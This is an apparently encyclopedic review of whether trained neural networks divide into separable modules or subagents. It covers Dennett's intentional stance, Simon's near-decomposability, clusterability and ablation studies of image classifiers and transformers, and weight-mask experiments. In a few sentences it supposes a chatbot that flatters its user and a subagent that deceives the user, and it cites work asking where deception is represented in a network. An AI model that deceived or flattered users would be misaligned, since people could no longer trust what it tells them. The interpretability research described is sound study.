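# Are trained neural networks modular enough to be divided into subagents?

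## Why a description in terms of subagents needs separable parts

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, hundreds of billions of them in the largest networks. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the program does its job well. Because nobody sets them by hand, the engineers who build a network often cannot explain how it produces a particular output. Some people, many of them in AI safety, try to make sense of a network by describing it as a collection of subagents, smaller agents that each have their own goal. If a chatbot flatters its user in one sentence and corrects him in the next, they might say that one subagent pursues approval and another pursues accuracy. This description assumes that the network has distinguishable parts. Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into such parts, and researchers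 can measure it.

### What a trained network consists of

The basic element of a network is the unit, or neuron: one number that the network computes. Units stand in layers, and each layer takes its input from the layers before it. The value of a unit on a given input is its activation, and the learned strength of a connection between two units is a weight. In the simplest design, a unit that receives the activations x₁, …, xₙ through the weights w₁, …, wₙ has the activation

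f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where b is a constant and f is some simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. With b = 0 and the weights 2 and −1, a unit that receives 3 and 4 has the activation 2. If it receives 1 and 4 instead, the sum is −2 and the activation is 0. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay as they are once training has ended, so whatever the network has learned must lie in the weights.

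During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. Nobody assigns a job to any unit or group of units, so if a network ends up with one part for faces and another for grammar, training produced that division.

Reinforcement learning trains a network to choose actions. The network receives an observation, such as a picture of a maze, and outputs a probability for each available move. Good outcomes earn a numerical reward, and training raises the probability of the moves that led to it. The resulting rule for choosing actions from observations is called a policy, and people often use the word for the network itself. The reward is part of the training procedure, so a policy trained with a reward for reaching the exit of a maze need not contain anything that represents the exit.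 Finding out what the policy actually moves toward takes further work.

### Attributing goals in order to predict

The best-known account of when it makes sense to credit a machine with goals is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess computer. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to the machine's electrical state, which would work in principle but be hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one relies on knowledge of the program, whose design divides the machine into functional parts, and assumes that each part does its job. The best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, in which one assumes that the machine has certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces), constraints (the rules) and information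 (the position, perhaps the opponent's weaknesses), and then works out the most rational move.

Dennett applied the same reasoning to a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. We can expect the mouse to go for the cheese without knowing anything about its nervous system. Dennett regards the decision to adopt the stance as pragmatic. He thinks doubts about whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires are misplaced, because the prediction is the same whatever one calls the things one ascribes to it. He also pointed out that the method assumes the system's design is optimal, so it fails wherever the design has a flaw.

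### Smaller agents inside a larger one

One can apply the same strategy to a system's parts. A homuncular description (from the Latin for "little man") explains a mind by treating its parts as simpler agents with beliefs, goals or tasks. The old objection is that such explanations are circular, because a little man who watches what the eyes deliver needs a mind of his own, which remains unexplained. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett answered the objection by making the little men less clever at every step. Dennett (2008) recounts in *Competition in the brain* how the designer of an AI program first divides the problem among evaluators, rememberers and overseers, then divides each of these into less clever ones, and so on until a homunculus only has to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do.

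The philosopher William Lycan built this idea into a general theory of the mind. *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* (Johnson, 2009) retells his example of a face recogniser. A viewpoint locator works out whether the face appears from the left, the right or the front. An analyser codes its features, a librarian compares the code with those in memory, and a public relations officer passes the matching name to the routine that speaks it. The analyser consists of a projector and a scanner, and the scanner contains a light meter, which works by means of photosensitive chemicals. Lycan made up the details to show the form of the explanation.

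In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor lists the conditions imposed by the approach of explaining an intelligent system by dividing it into parts. The parts' capacities must differ from the whole's and be simpler, and the division must continue until no part is intelligent. Figdor argues that science does without these conditions. Planets and the nuclei of their atoms both rotate, but that doesn't make it empty to explain one by the other. A standard model of learning by prediction applies both to whole animals and to assemblies of neurons. If Figdor is right, nothing in principle rules out a part of a network pursuing a goal in the same sense as the whole network does.

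Subagents need that permission more than Lycan's homunculi do. The librarian in the face recogniser has a task only because it helps to recognise faces, whereas a subagent has a goal that may conflict with its neighbours' goals. Dennett himself moved some way towards this picture. In 2008 he still thought the approach of *Brainstorms* basically right, but he regretted the word "committee", which suggested an orderly bureaucracy, because he had come to believe that brain cells compete for energy and influence. Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The discontinuity of levels in cognitive science*, see a tension here, because if even neurons must be described in terms of goals, the division into ever simpler agents may never reach a bottom level that can be explained mechanically. This difficulty is less serious for artificial networks, whose units compute weighted sums and have no metabolism.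 Dennett himself contrasted brains with computers, in which no circuit risks starving.

### The argument for subagents and the evidence it calls for

Three words need keeping apart from here on. A part is any portion of a network that someone singles out, with no claim that it is separable. A module is a part that some stated measure shows to be separable from the rest. A subagent is a module that itself pursues a goal. The case for describing a network as a set of subagents then runs as follows:

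1. To give a part its own goal, one must be able to say where the part ends.
2. Trained networks have parts with such boundaries.
3. Some of those parts pursue goals.

Conclusion: the network is made of subagents.

The premises establish only that the network contains some subagents, which is weaker than the conclusion. A network could contain two or three subagents while ordinary machinery did most of the computation. If trained networks have no separable parts, then by premise 1 there is nothing for the separate goals to belong to, and the conclusion fails. If they do have separable parts, premise 3 still needs its own evidence. Measurements of modularity can therefore refute the subagent description but cannot establish it on their own.

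Premise 1 concerns what it takes to attribute a goal, so no experiment on a network settles it directly. The main reason to accept it comes from Dennett's method. To predict the chess computer, one has to know what information it has and what counts as its move. This is easy for the whole machine, since the position goes in and the move comes out. For a group of units in the middle of a network, someone has to decide which incoming activations are the group's information and which outgoing ones are its actions. If the boundary is moved, a computation that was internal to the group becomes an input from outside, and the goal that best fits the group may change.

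An opponent can answer that the intentional stance does not depend on a system's internal structure. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts anything the strategy predicts as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". A description with two competing goals might predict a chatbot's replies well even if neither goal were stored in a separate part of the weights. Johnson's criticism of Lycan partly supports the opponent. Johnson argues that dividing a function into subfunctions does not identify the physical parts that carry them out. Anatomists found the organ that pumps blood, but nobody has found a part that corresponds to the librarian. Similarly, Johnson says a gene is a way of describing a stretch of DNA, not a further component that one could find by taking the DNA apart.

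Whether a description in terms of subagents needs separable parts depends on its purpose. Someone who only wants to forecast a network's outputs can describe it as having two goals without specifying where one subagent ends and the other begins. But suppose someone claims that one subagent deceives the user while another would have told the truth, or proposes to delete the first and keep the second. Both the claim and the proposal are about the inside of the network, so they require parts that can be separated.

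#### Weak links and selective damage

Few parts of any real system are completely isolated, so premise 2 needs a notion of separateness that allows some interaction. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, supplied one in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. It is then approximately true that each subsystem behaves independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run.

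Simon's illustration was a well-insulated building, divided by good walls into rooms and by thin partitions into cubicles within each room. The rates at which heat flows between every pair of cubicles can be written as a table of numbers. If the cubicles of each room are listed next to one another, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than a small number ε. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each, one cubicle in each room touches the dividing wall, and heat passes a hundred times more readily through a partition than through the wall. If a temperature difference inside a room halves every 21 minutes, the difference between the rooms takes about 69 hours to halve. For a day or so, one can treat each room as isolated. After that, one needs almost nothing more than a single temperature for each room to work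 out how it affects the other.

Applied to a network, the table would hold the weights between units, and the blocks would be candidate modules. Simon's result does not carry over exactly, because it is about systems that change over time, and a network that labels a photograph runs through its layers once and stops. For a policy that acts step after step, "the short run" could mean a few moves. It is a further question how weak the links must be before a part can have its own goal.

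Simon also argued that complex things in nature tend to be nearly decomposable. He imagined two watchmakers who build watches of a thousand parts. One adds the parts singly, and his unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. The other builds stable subassemblies of ten. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the first watchmaker needs roughly four thousand times as long per watch. Simon reasoned that evolution likewise favours forms that can be reached through stable intermediate steps. This argument probably does not carry over to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and a half-trained network does not fall apart when training is interrupted. However, Simon's caution that systems without such a structure may escape our understanding does apply to neural networks. The world may look more modular than it is because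 the modular portions are the ones we manage to study.

Weak connections between groups of units (structural modularity) would be one kind of evidence for premise 2, but limited evidence. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that biologists mapped every neuron and connection in a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, and that the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. The other kind of evidence is functional modularity, which means that different parts carry out different functions, so that each can be damaged without harming the others. Researchers test for this with ablation, in which they remove a part's activations or weights, or replace them with uninformative values such as averages, and check what the network can no longer do.

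Ablation resembles the study of patients with brain injuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes people who have lost the ability to recognise faces, or to see motion, while the rest of their cognition seems normal. Suppose that removing group A from a language model drops its score on grammar from 95 to 60 and leaves arithmetic at 90. This could mean that group A handles grammar, or that grammar is more fragile and any damage of that size would have impaired it first. If removing group B then ruins arithmetic and spares grammar, grammar's fragility cannot explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, a term that Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955.

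Even a double dissociation shows only that grammar depends on A in a way that arithmetic does not. A may still take part in other functions that nobody tested. In the encyclopedia, strong localisation therefore means that circuitry is both confined to a limited area and dedicated to one system. He and colleagues raise the corresponding question about deception in AI systems, asking whether the network's representations of the truth and of an intention to deceive sit in particular parts or spread throughout. If they spread throughout, the second premise of an argument that treats the deceiver as a subagent fails.

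#### A module that wants nothing

A grammar parser shows why premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who made "module" a standard term in the study of the mind, held that a parser has access only to the sound of an utterance and its own store of grammar, not to anything else the person knows. It also runs automatically, so a native English speaker cannot choose to hear English as mere noise. If a language model contained a part like this, ablating it would wreck the model's grammar and leave its arithmetic intact. The part would pass every test of separability, but it would have no goals. Describing it as a mechanism that assigns structure to sentences would predict everything it does, and attributing to it a desire for well-formed sentences would not improve the predictions.

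Fodor's wider view makes it harder to get from modules to subagents. According to the encyclopedia, he thought that perception and language are modular but that the systems which fix beliefs and decide what to do are not. If trained networks resembled the mind as Fodor saw it, the separable parts would have no goals, and whatever pursued goals would be spread too widely to count as a part. Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers hold that the whole mind is modular, including planning and decision-making, but they use a looser definition of a module. Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, notes that evolutionary psychologists typically use the word for any cognitive system with an evolved function, whether or not it is isolated from the rest of the mind. A module of that kind would not satisfy premise 1 without further evidence about its boundaries.

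Evidence for or against premise 3 is therefore about how a part behaves when circumstances change. If a part has a goal, it should produce different outputs in different situations so as to reach the same result. This prediction can fail, and formal tests of goal pursuit make it exact. Some philosophers think that no such evidence could suffice. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) reports that Maxwell Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, argue that psychological words make sense only when applied to the whole animal. They call applying these words to its parts the mereological fallacy. Dennett replies, in a remark Figdor quotes, that the parts have only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of these capacities. On Dennett's view, a part deserves a psychological description if that description predicts its behavior better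 than the manageable alternatives do.

Samuels records an older complaint that psychologists who explained reasoning by a faculty of reason had merely renamed what they meant to explain. Someone who explains a chatbot's flattery by a subagent that seeks approval is open to the same complaint until they can identify that part of the network and predict what it will do in an untested case.

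## Clusters in the graph of a network's weights

A network whose weights fall into blocks, like the heat flows in Simon's building, has high structural modularity, also called clusterability. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) developed a way to measure it and applied their method to image classifiers. Those classifiers are small or old by today's standards, so the results are of historical interest, but researchers still use the method.

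### Scoring a division into groups

The method turns the network into a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each unit is a point, including the input pixels and the outputs. A line joins two units in neighbouring layers if a weight connects them, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight, so weights of 3 and −3 both count as 3. The graph leaves out the constants b and anything that happens when the network runs. For convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image, each point is a channel, which holds the results of one filter at all positions.

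Taking absolute values treats a connection that excites a unit the same as one that suppresses it. Other measures keep the sign. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) scores groups by how much the positive weights inside them exceed what chance would give, minus the same excess for negative weights. This score would separate two units that strongly suppress each other, whereas Filan's measure would group them.

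Suppose someone has divided the units into groups X₁, …, Xₖ. Let W(Xᵢ, rest) be the total strength of the lines that lead from group Xᵢ to other groups. Let vol(Xᵢ) be the sum, over all units in the group, of the strengths of all their lines, which counts a line inside the group twice. The normalized cut is

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ).

A low cut means the groups are well separated. For example, a tiny network could have inputs 1 and 2 and hidden units 3 and 4, with weights of 9 between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 4, and weights of 1 on the other two connections. The natural groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and the connections between them have a total weight of 2. Each unit's connections have a total weight of 10, so each group has a volume of 20. The cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If all four weights were 5, the volumes would still be 20, but the total weight between the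 groups would be 10 and the cut would be 10/20 + 10/20 = 1.0.

Each term in the sum is the probability that a random step from inside a group leads out of it. The step starts at a unit in the group, chosen with probability proportional to the total strength of its connections, and follows one of that unit's lines, chosen in proportion to the line's strength. The chance of leaving is 10% for each group in the first version of the example and 50% in the second. The normalized cut adds up these chances, so dividing it by the number of groups gives the average chance of leaving. Simon's two-room building has a cut of about 0.01, so a step from inside a room would cross the wall about one time in 200.

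#### Finding the groups

No known fast method always finds the division with the lowest cut, but spectral clustering finds an approximate answer. It gives each unit a number close to the average of its neighbours' numbers, where stronger connections count for more. Giving every unit the same number does this perfectly but doesn't separate the units into groups. In the example with weights 9 and 1, the next-best choice gives units 1 and 3 the number 1 and units 2 and 4 the number −1. The neighbours of unit 1 then average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which is 0.2 below unit 1's own number. Sorting the units by their numbers recovers the two groups.

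Let A be the matrix of connection strengths and D the diagonal matrix of each unit's total strength. The lists of numbers are the eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A), which means that multiplying them by this matrix only rescales them. The scaling factor, or eigenvalue (0.2 in the example), measures the mismatch. To find k groups, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which gives each unit k numbers, and puts units with similar numbers in the same group. The answer is approximate, so a network may have a better division than the one the algorithm returns.

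The researcher has to choose k, the number of groups. Filan and colleagues mostly used 12, and got similar results with 4, 7 and 10. But with 2 groups, none of their networks stood out from randomly rearranged ones, and all the cuts scored between 0.31 and 0.33. A two-way division most likely just separates the early layers from the late ones, so these scores probably have little to do with modules. If all weights in a network of their design were equal, cutting it between the first and second hidden layers would score about 0.34.

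#### The shuffle control

A network whose weights differ in size will usually, by chance, have some division with a fairly low cut. Removing weights lowers the cut further, because a sparse graph is easier to divide. Filan and colleagues therefore make 50 copies of each trained network and randomly shuffle the weights within each layer of each copy. They cluster the copies in the same way as the original and compare the cuts.

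A network has high absolute clusterability if its cut is low, and high relative clusterability if its cut is low compared with the cuts of its own shuffled copies. The four-unit example has high absolute clusterability, but its relative clusterability is unremarkable, because two 9s and two 1s can fill the four positions in only six ways, and two of those six score 0.2 (the other four score at least 1.05). In a layer with 65,536 weights, shuffling would hardly ever produce such a tidy arrangement, so the comparison is informative.

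Neither property depends only on what the network computes. Suppose the activation function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. If we multiply the weights and the constant that feed unit 3 by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network's outputs stay the same, but the cut between {1, 3} and {2, 4} in the example (which leaves out the outgoing weights) rises from 0.2 to 0.44. When Filan and colleagues train networks to be clusterable, they fix the scale of the units so that training cannot make a network appear more clusterable just by rescaling them. Their basic measurement of ordinary multilayer perceptrons uses the weights as they are.

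### Image classifiers in 2020 and 2021

Filan and colleagues began with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit receives a connection from every unit in the previous layer. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and learned to classify small grey images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). After ordinary training, they pruned the networks by gradually setting the smallest weights to zero while training continued, until 90% of the weights were zero. They expected pruning to encourage modules, because pressure to keep connections few may be one reason biological networks are modular.

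Before training, the cuts lay between 10.2 and 10.4. With 12 groups the highest possible value is 12, and equal weights spread evenly over 12 equal groups would give 11. Each row of the table is an average over five networks. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, and an L1 penalty penalises the total absolute size of the weights. VGG is a family of larger CNNs, trained here on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

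| Network and training | Cut | Average cut of shuffled copies | Networks with a lower cut than all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits, not pruned | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
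| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The ordinary MLPs became more clusterable with training, and more so than their weights alone would explain. But most of the drop in the cut after pruning also appears in the shuffled copies, so it comes from sparsity. Even with dropout and pruning, a step from inside one of the digit network's groups leaves the group about 70% of the time, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies and roughly 86% before training. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 work replaced, described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", though less so than untrained or shuffled ones. That description also fits the 2021 figures, since a group that sends 70% of its connection strength elsewhere is far less separate than Simon's rooms, where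 the figure was half a percent.

The rows in which the shuffled copies score much lower than the trained network are harder to interpret. The VGGs trained without dropout have a cut of 8.13, and randomly rearranging their weights lowers it to 3.60. A likely explanation is that these networks have a few very large weights per layer. Shuffling scatters them into small isolated pairs, whereas training lines them up so that a strong connection in one layer feeds a strong connection in the next. If so, training tied these networks together more tightly than chance would. Low cuts can also be misleading. With another penalty on large weights, L2, Filan and colleagues sometimes found cuts near zero because a handful of units had become cut off from the rest of the network. They retrained those networks because the score did not describe most of the units.

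#### Where clusterability failed to appear

The 2020 paper had already reported mixed results on CIFAR-10. It used 4 groups and 320 shuffles, so its cuts of around 2 can't be compared with those in the table. Its MLPs, trained on shrunken greyscale versions of the photographs, reached only 42% accuracy. Without dropout, one of ten networks was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten were more clusterable than all of theirs.

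In 2021, VGGs on CIFAR-10 passed the shuffle test reliably only when training combined dropout with pruning. VGGs trained in the standard way, with dropout and an L2 penalty but no pruning, had an average cut of 8.36 against 8.25 for their shuffled copies, and only one of five had a lower cut than all its copies. Small CNNs mostly failed too, although unpruned ones with an L2 penalty passed easily, with a cut of 8.05 on the digits against 10.25 for their shuffled copies.

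Each of six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, had a lower cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. Some of the margins are tiny. ResNet-50 had a cut of 4.125, compared with an average of 4.185 for its copies, and Inception-V3 had 2.906 compared with 2.938. The gap was wider for VGG-16, at 7.800 compared with 8.213. The ResNet-50 copies vary so little that a gap of 1.4% is statistically clear, but it would hardly matter to someone looking for separable parts. Inception-V3 has a low cut mainly because its designers built it from parallel branches, which the shuffled copies keep.

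#### What produces the clusters

Filan and colleagues tested whether clusterability comes from learning or from the training procedure alone. They trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks could not learn. The cut stayed at its starting value, and after pruning it was almost the same as in the shuffled copies (9.34 against 9.33). With only 3,000 random images and no dropout, the networks memorised the labels, and each of the ten became more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies. Networks therefore seem to need to learn something to become clusterable, even if what they learn is meaningless.

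Another possibility is that pruning alone creates the clusters by determining which connections survive. The researchers tested this with a stricter shuffle, which rearranges the surviving weights among their positions and leaves the zeros in place. Networks shuffled this way had lower cuts than those shuffled the ordinary way, so pruning does remove weights in a pattern that favours clusters. The trained networks had lower cuts still, so the sizes of the remaining weights also matter.

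The more interesting hypothesis for the question of subagents is that clusters form because different parts of the network compute different things. Filan and colleagues built datasets to test it. Each image in the "halves" data shows two digits side by side. In one version both digits are the same, and the network has to name the digit. In the other the digits are unrelated, and the network has to give the last digit of their sum (5 for 7 and 8). Here the network would benefit from processing the two digits separately and combining the results at the end.

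With unrelated digits, the pruned networks had a cut of 8.46 and their copies 9.18. With identical digits, the figures were 8.92 and 9.04. These results fit the hypothesis. On clothing images, the pattern held for relative clusterability but not for the cut itself, which was slightly higher for unrelated images (8.64) than for identical ones (8.45). The researchers also mixed two kinds of data, digits and pictures of vertical lines to be counted. If the network kept one region for digits and another for lines, the mixture should have given lower cuts than either kind alone. The mixture's cut was 7.96, between the 8.88 for digits and the 7.36 for lines. Filan and colleagues had doubts about this test because the line images are so artificial.

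Training can also produce much stronger clusters without reducing accuracy. Before training, the researchers randomly assigned each hidden unit one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between units with the same tag by 4.6 and all others by 0.6. They then trained and pruned as usual. On the digits, the cut fell to 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffled copies, and accuracy was 98.3%. A modular solution therefore existed that ordinary training did not reach. The method had little effect on CNNs.

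### Whether the clusters do anything

A group of units can be weakly connected to the rest of the network and still have no function of its own. The 2020 paper made a first attempt to test for function, using ablation. It divided an MLP trained on clothing images into ten clusters and cut off the input to one piece at a time, where a piece is the units of one cluster that lie in one layer. A piece counted as important if it held at least 5% of its layer and if removing it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than removing any of 100 random groups of the same size. Some pieces met all these conditions, but many were too small or made too little difference. The paper warned that this work provided almost no understanding of what any module was for.

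Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ran a more systematic test in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They divided small networks into 16 clusters and ImageNet networks into 32, then compared the piece of each cluster within a layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. They tested whether each piece was important, meaning that the network loses accuracy without it, and coherent, meaning that its units work on related features of the input.

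They also used ablation as one of two measures of coherence. If removing a piece ruins the recognition of cats but not of trucks, for example, the piece is coherent with respect to class labels. The other measure was feature visualization, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image until the piece's units respond as strongly as possible. If a single image can strongly excite all the units, they probably detect related things.

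The results differ between the exceptional pieces and the typical one. Hod and colleagues ranked each piece among its random counterparts and combined the ranks into one statistic per network. In every network they ablated, more pieces ranked near the top for importance than chance would predict. They also computed an average effect, in which 1 means that a piece has as much effect as a random group, and values above 1, up to 2, mean that it has more. The next table gives this average for clusters derived from the weights of the whole network.

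| Network | Loss of accuracy after ablation | Difference in damage between classes | Response to the optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small CNN, digits | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | not tested |

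A value of 1.21 corresponds to roughly 50% more damage than a random group causes, and 0.68 to roughly half as much. So the typical cluster mattered more than a random group in the MLP and VGG-16, less in the small CNN and the VGG on CIFAR-10, and slightly less in ResNet-18. A network can have unusually many important pieces and still have a low average if many of its other pieces hardly matter. Hod and colleagues count the excess of important pieces as a positive result. It is useful for finding places worth a closer look, but it gives much less support to the claim that the clusters as a whole are the network's working parts.

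The second column is the strongest evidence against that claim. Removing a cluster hurt the different classes more evenly than removing random units did, in every network and with every way of clustering. Removing a part that served to recognise animals, for example, would have hurt them less evenly. The clusters did better on the optimised images, but mostly by a few percent. The effect was larger, 1.33 to 1.38, in the CIFAR-10 networks when Hod and colleagues built the graph from correlations between activations instead of from weights. They conclude that all ways of clustering gave similar results. That is roughly true for importance, but on the optimised images, clustering by weights did clearly worse.

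Hod and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not identify what a cluster does or how clusters relate to one another. It also cannot show a double dissociation, because it compares each cluster with random units rather than comparing two clusters on two functions. Another approach is to start from a function and look for the weights that carry it out.

### Transformers and other networks since 2025

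Most current language models and many image classifiers are transformers, which are made of blocks. Each block contains an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text or image, and a small MLP. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) applied Filan's method to the MLPs of DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs, and left out the attention weights. Zhang reports the modularity gap, the average cut of the shuffled copies minus the cut of the network itself.

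The original network had a gap of 0.27, so its weights were more modular than chance, as in the older ImageNet networks. Pruning 70% of the weights doubled the gap to 0.54, and pruning 90% raised it to 1.03. Much of the increase comes from the pattern of missing weights. With the stricter shuffle, which leaves the zeros in place, the gap of the 70%-pruned network was only 0.33. The 90%-pruned network was the most modular, but it recognised only 62% of the photographs, down from 84%.

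Zhang then examined whether the more modular networks also make decisions in a more modular way. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a class circuit, a small set of activations that still reproduces the network's decisions about that class when all other activations are set to average values. These circuits contained on average 15.0% of the activations in the original network and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the pruned networks. Circuits of different classes overlapped at least as much after pruning as before. The circuits in the pruned networks contained far fewer weights, but only because those networks had far fewer weights overall.

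Zhang tested whether the circuits are an artefact of the search by pruning a network without retraining it and then putting back some of the removed weights. Weights from a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, while equally many weights from elsewhere undid at most 42%, so the circuits do contain what the class depends on. The study compares the overall modularity of the weights with the size of the circuits, so a particular cluster might still coincide with a particular circuit. But it does show that a network's weights can become much more modular without its decisions becoming any easier to separate.

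That conclusion is about pruning, which removes weights from a network that has already learned its task. Networks that learn under pressure to be modular may behave differently. Two experiments bear on whether weak links between parts of such a network lead to separate functions. Zhang reports that Golechha and colleagues (2025) trained CNNs for clusterability and got smaller class circuits, but that the clusters were no more specialised in particular classes than before. Zhang also cites Béna and Goodman (2025), who built small networks out of modules and found that the modules specialised only when there were extremely few connections between them. Filan's MLPs have a 70% chance of leaving a cluster, so their clusters are nowhere near that weakly connected.

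Other recent work adds penalties during training to induce modules. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that the weights of small networks separate into one module per independent input as a penalty modelled on noise in the brain grows stronger. The study counts the modules using the same eigenvalues as spectral clustering. Four modules produce four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1, so nobody has to choose the number of groups in advance. The effect disappeared in a linear network, which lacks the function f that bends the weighted sum. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies a penalty on long connections to reinforcement-learning agents. These results show that modular networks are possible, as the clusterable starting weights had already suggested, but they aren't evidence about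 networks trained without such penalties.

For large language models, researchers have also formed groups from activations rather than weights. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) recorded the activations of 4,096 units at each of 64 points in the language model OLMo3-7B on 1,000 samples, and linked each unit to the 20 others whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. A community-detection algorithm then found between 6 and 87 groups per layer. Units in a group may rise and fall together because they receive the same input, even without strong connections between them, so these groups do not show that the model's weights divide into weakly linked parts.

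## Whether separate groups of weights carry out separate functions

Weakly linked clusters would support the subagent description only if they did different jobs. When Hod and colleagues removed clusters from image classifiers, the damage was no more selective than when they removed random units. But units may have been the wrong pieces to remove. A network is functionally modular if one can damage a part without harming the functions of the others, even if the parts are not groups of units and the connections between them are not weak.

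Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that a unit can simply pass a number along while the weights do the computing. Suppose unit 7 receives connections from units 1 and 2, which are active only when the network adds, and from units 3 and 4, which are active only when it multiplies. A method that sorts units into groups would find unit 7 equally connected to both pairs and count this as evidence against modularity. But two of the four incoming weights matter only for addition, and the other two only for multiplication. Separate groups of weights can therefore carry out separate functions even when they share units.

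### Learning which weights a function needs

Csordás and colleagues first train a network on a whole task, such as adding and multiplying, and then freeze its weights. Next they look for the smallest set of weights that can still perform one subtask, such as addition. They do this by training a mask, a list with a one for every weight to keep and a zero for every weight to delete.

Training makes small adjustments, so it cannot directly learn a mask whose entries are only one or zero. Each weight i therefore gets an adjustable number lᵢ, and the program keeps the weight with probability 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)). All these probabilities start at 0.9. At every step, the program draws several random masks, runs the masked networks on addition examples only, and adjusts the lᵢ to reduce the error plus a penalty, α(l₁ + l₂ + …). The penalty pushes every probability down, so a weight stays in the mask only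 if removing it makes addition worse. After training, the mask consists of the weights with a probability above one half.

The researcher has to choose α. If it is too small, the mask keeps weights that addition doesn't need, and two functions seem to share more weights than they do. If it is too large, the mask removes weights that addition does need. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the whole task, raising α until accuracy starts to drop and then lowering it slightly.

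A mask for addition picks out a subnetwork. If this subnetwork can add but not multiply, its weights are enough for addition but not for multiplication, though multiplication may still use them. To find out, Csordás and colleagues invert the mask, which deletes the weights that addition needs and keeps the rest, and then test both operations. Repeating this with each operation's mask gives a damage matrix, a table of how much ablating each part harms each function.

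A mask might create a function instead of finding one, since other researchers had shown that a well-chosen mask can make even an untrained network with random weights perform simple tasks fairly well. Csordás and colleagues therefore masked roughly half of a network's layers and left the rest whole. Accuracy fell only slightly in every case except their largest network on one of the addition tasks, so the masked layers usually still produced activations that the other layers could use. The masks were also stable, with two masks trained separately for the same function overlapping by 93%, measured as the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either.

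### Two operations, and one operation twice

In the first arithmetic experiment, a network received two two-digit numbers and a signal for the operation, and had to give the last two digits of their sum or product. Csordás and colleagues trained both an MLP with five layers of 2,000 units and an LSTM, a recurrent network that works through several steps and feeds its activations from each step into the next. In both networks, multiplication used 3.8 times more weights than addition. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the input and output layers.

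Each subnetwork got 100% on its own operation and at most 3% on the other. The MLP's addition subnetwork tended to add even when given multiplication problems. On the other operation, the LSTM's subnetworks mostly gave neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that the two operations were more entangled in the LSTM.

The inverted masks separated the two operations less clearly. Deleting the addition weights from the MLP lowered accuracy to 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication, a fairly selective effect. But deleting the multiplication weights lowered accuracy to 17% on multiplication and 20% on addition. In the LSTM, either deletion left accuracy on both operations at 6% or less. This is not a double dissociation, even though each operation has a subnetwork that can perform it alone. The two subnetworks share weights, and the multiplication subnetwork is so much larger that deleting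 it also does more damage.

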